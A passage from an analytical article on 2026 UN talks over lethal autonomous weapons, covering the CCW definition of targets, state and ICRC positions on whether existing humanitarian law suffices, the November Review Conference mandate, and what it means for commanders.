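He also recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. If they choose only a category and the weapon determines which objects belong to it, the weapon is still autonomous. This helps classify the drone swarm launched at a formation of tanks that then scatters. People have chosen the targets while the swarm attacks that formation, but the model selects the targets once the drones look for anything that resembles a tank. The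 chair did not address a weapon that passes from one situation to the other in flight.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a commentary on the definition, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" The subtitle fairly describes a clause that the chair had to explain orally on the night it was adopted.

### Is existing law enough?

No state in the September debates disputed that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether it needs additions. The positions of the large military powers come mostly from short statements, because none of the six in the table submitted a working paper in 2026, according to the list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

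| State or body | Is existing law enough? | Testing or explainability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary guidelines to a treaty | Not in its 3 September statement |
| Russia | Yes | Not in its September statements |
| Israel | Resisted binding rules, according to EU diplomats | No position apparent |
| India | Has opposed a push for new rules at the UN General Assembly | No position apparent |
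| China | Supports developing rules by consensus within the CCW | Not in its September statement |
| United Kingdom | Resisted binding rules, according to EU diplomats | Supports controls over a weapon's whole life cycle; no view on explainability apparent |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | No, they want a binding protocol | Focused on human control |
| ICRC | No, it wants further prohibitions | Calls the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential |

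According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a meeting in September that nobody had given convincing reasons for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. Whether such weapons reduce harm depends on their error rates where they are used, and a state that chooses its own methods of control need not publish those rates.

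The United States was more comfortable with the September draft than its later stance might suggest. Its delegate said the text drew a sound line between prohibited and regulated systems and was strong enough to continue working from. The text still had to state existing law accurately and clearly mark anything that went beyond it. Whether existing law requires reliability and explainability determines whether a commander who ignores them breaks the law or only falls short of good practice. In 2025 the United States had submitted a working paper on the autonomy aspect of these weapons, while its testing requirements are in its own directive.

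Britain and Israel concentrated on what human control means, and both supported changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel feared that the original word order implied continuous supervision. It said that people may exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to launch (from another United Nations transcript of the same session). The British delegate called human control only one part of a broader set of controls and pointed to Article 57, which already requires attackers to judge expected effects. Singapore objected to a proposal that humans remain able to act on their judgement throughout an operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond.

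Judgement exercised beforehand can be enough for a weapon whose errors are known. But if the model relies on an undiscovered shortcut, the designers, the planners and the officer who launches the weapon can each do their part carefully and still share the same false belief about what the model recognises. The British emphasis on the whole life cycle helps because it includes the model's development in the laboratory.

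India has been the least forthcoming of the large powers. It was one of four states that voted against a 2023 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and it submitted a general working paper in 2025. China said in September that it supported the continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention. China's earlier proposals were narrow. In 2022 it suggested banning weapons with a set of features that included being impossible to stop once launched, so the ban would not cover a drone that an operator can recall.

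The seven states that later proposed treaty talks see the absence of common rules as a danger in itself. Austria warned in September that having many national interpretations would undermine the law. Panama argued that without human control nobody could establish who was responsible for a violation. Austria, Belgium and Brazil also regretted the loss of a paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In den Bosch had removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties.

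The ICRC told the group that existing IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, though they need not control the weapon directly. It also wants two rules that go beyond the adopted elements. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the second would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can become a military target and then stop being one, and the ICRC gives the example of a bus that briefly carries soldiers but is carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes.

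That limit would remove much of the difficulty with farm trucks that haul shells, since a weapon could not lawfully seek them. It would help less with spurious features, because it would govern which kinds of object a commander may tell the weapon to attack. A weapon whose model labels shaded trucks as tanks would still strike them under an order to attack only tanks.

Türkiye made the sceptics' case most fully. Before joining the consensus, it stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations and that the word "must" binds each state only to the extent of its existing duties. It also said that the report does not require anyone to share source code or training data. An investigator would need the training data to check, for example, whether every tank in it stood beside a wood.

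States also disagreed over whether the text should refer only to IHL or to international law more widely. Israel wanted only IHL, while Panama and Bangladesh wanted to include human rights law. The chair borrowed wording from the Convention's preamble, which refers to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict. In the MH17 case, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for violating the right to life, so a text limited to IHL would have omitted the human rights law applied in the most useful judgment on misidentified targets.

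### The Review Conference of November 2026

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states when it called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, the number of states supporting negotiations had risen above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

In October 2026 the seven states proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). General Assembly votes do not bind the Convention's parties, and a single objection in Geneva can block a decision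 there.

Russia objected to the agenda on 16 November, the first day of the Seventh Review Conference. It blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued talking informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred the term "international instrument". This account comes from *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR.

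Early on 21 November, negotiators announced a deal that gives the expert group a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, the parties will decide only after the drafting whether to adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving without a deal.

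The Swiss presidency called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots, which counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to one, called the mandate diluted. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology "is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

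The new mandate goes further than the old one because "elaborate an instrument" implies drafting and "formulate elements" did not. But decisions still require consensus, so the states that blocked a commitment to binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

### What changes for a commander

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon in December 2026 has the same legal duties as before the conference, because the new instrument does not exist yet. If it becomes a protocol, it will bind only the states that join it. Even then, it will not cover an officer who approves targets from a decision-support system unless the drafters widen the definition of autonomous weapons.

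The September text may still affect how a court or a military inquiry applies existing duties, especially the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. A government that joined a consensus on testing weapons and making their effects understandable in different circumstances will find it harder to claim that testing was impracticable, and a lawyer for the victims of a strike could already cite that consensus against it in court.

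The government would have good replies. Most of the testing provisions use the word "should", and Türkiye's declaration shows that at least one state joined on the understanding that it was accepting nothing new. Lawyers may use later agreements between a treaty's parties to interpret it, but the Convention and Additional Protocol I have different parties. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are parties to the Convention but not the Protocol, so a text adopted in Geneva is not an agreement among the Protocol's parties about what Article 57 means.

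States declined to adopt binding rules on reliability, but a government should not be able to rely on that to argue that the law does not require reliable models. When states cannot agree on an additional rule, the existing rules still apply. The European Court needed no new treaty to find that Russia had broken the rule of distinction by deploying a launcher that could not recognise an airliner.
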